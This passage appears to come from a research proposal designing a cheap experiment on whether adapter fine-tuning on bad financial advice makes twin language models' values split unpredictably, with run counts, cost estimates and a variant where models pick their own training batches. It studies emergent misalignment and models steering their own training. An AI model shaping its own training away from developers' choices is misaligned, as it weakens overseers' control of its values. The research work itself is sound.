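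The updates could alternate between bad financial advice, good advice of the same length and everyday instructions. Matching the lengths would avoid the misleading realignment that Rao and colleagues first saw. With 50 pairs at each of five distances and 50 identical pairs as controls, the experiment would need 600 runs. If each run took ten minutes on one graphics processor, they would take 100 hours in total.

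If a tenth of pairs split at the largest distance, then among the 200 pairs at the four smaller distances, about 13 should split if φ = 0.08, about eight if φ = 0.18, and at most one if φ = 1. The experiment could therefore give a first answer by distinguishing 0.08 from 1, but it couldn't distinguish 0.08 from 0.18. Judging 400 answers from every model would mean judging 240,000 answers. To save money, researchers could give every model the log-likelihood score and use several judges only for pairs that seem to have split and a random sample of the rest.

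Another 100 pairs of runs could test recovery, with 20 pairs at each of five sizes of push. At ten minutes a run, this would add about 33 hours.

Adapter training covers only a small part of weight space, and the frozen weights may keep restoring the model's original values. A result that favours a broad attractor would therefore need to be repeated with all the weights trainable. Persistent splits would be harder to dismiss, because they would show that training even a few thousand parameters can make a model's values unpredictable.

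The cheap version can also test what happens when models influence their own training. Before each block of updates, researchers could offer both twins the same two batches and let each choose one to train on next. If pairs diverge when the twins choose their batches but not when the batches are fixed, the unpredictability comes from the models' choices. Developers could then reduce it by choosing the data themselves.
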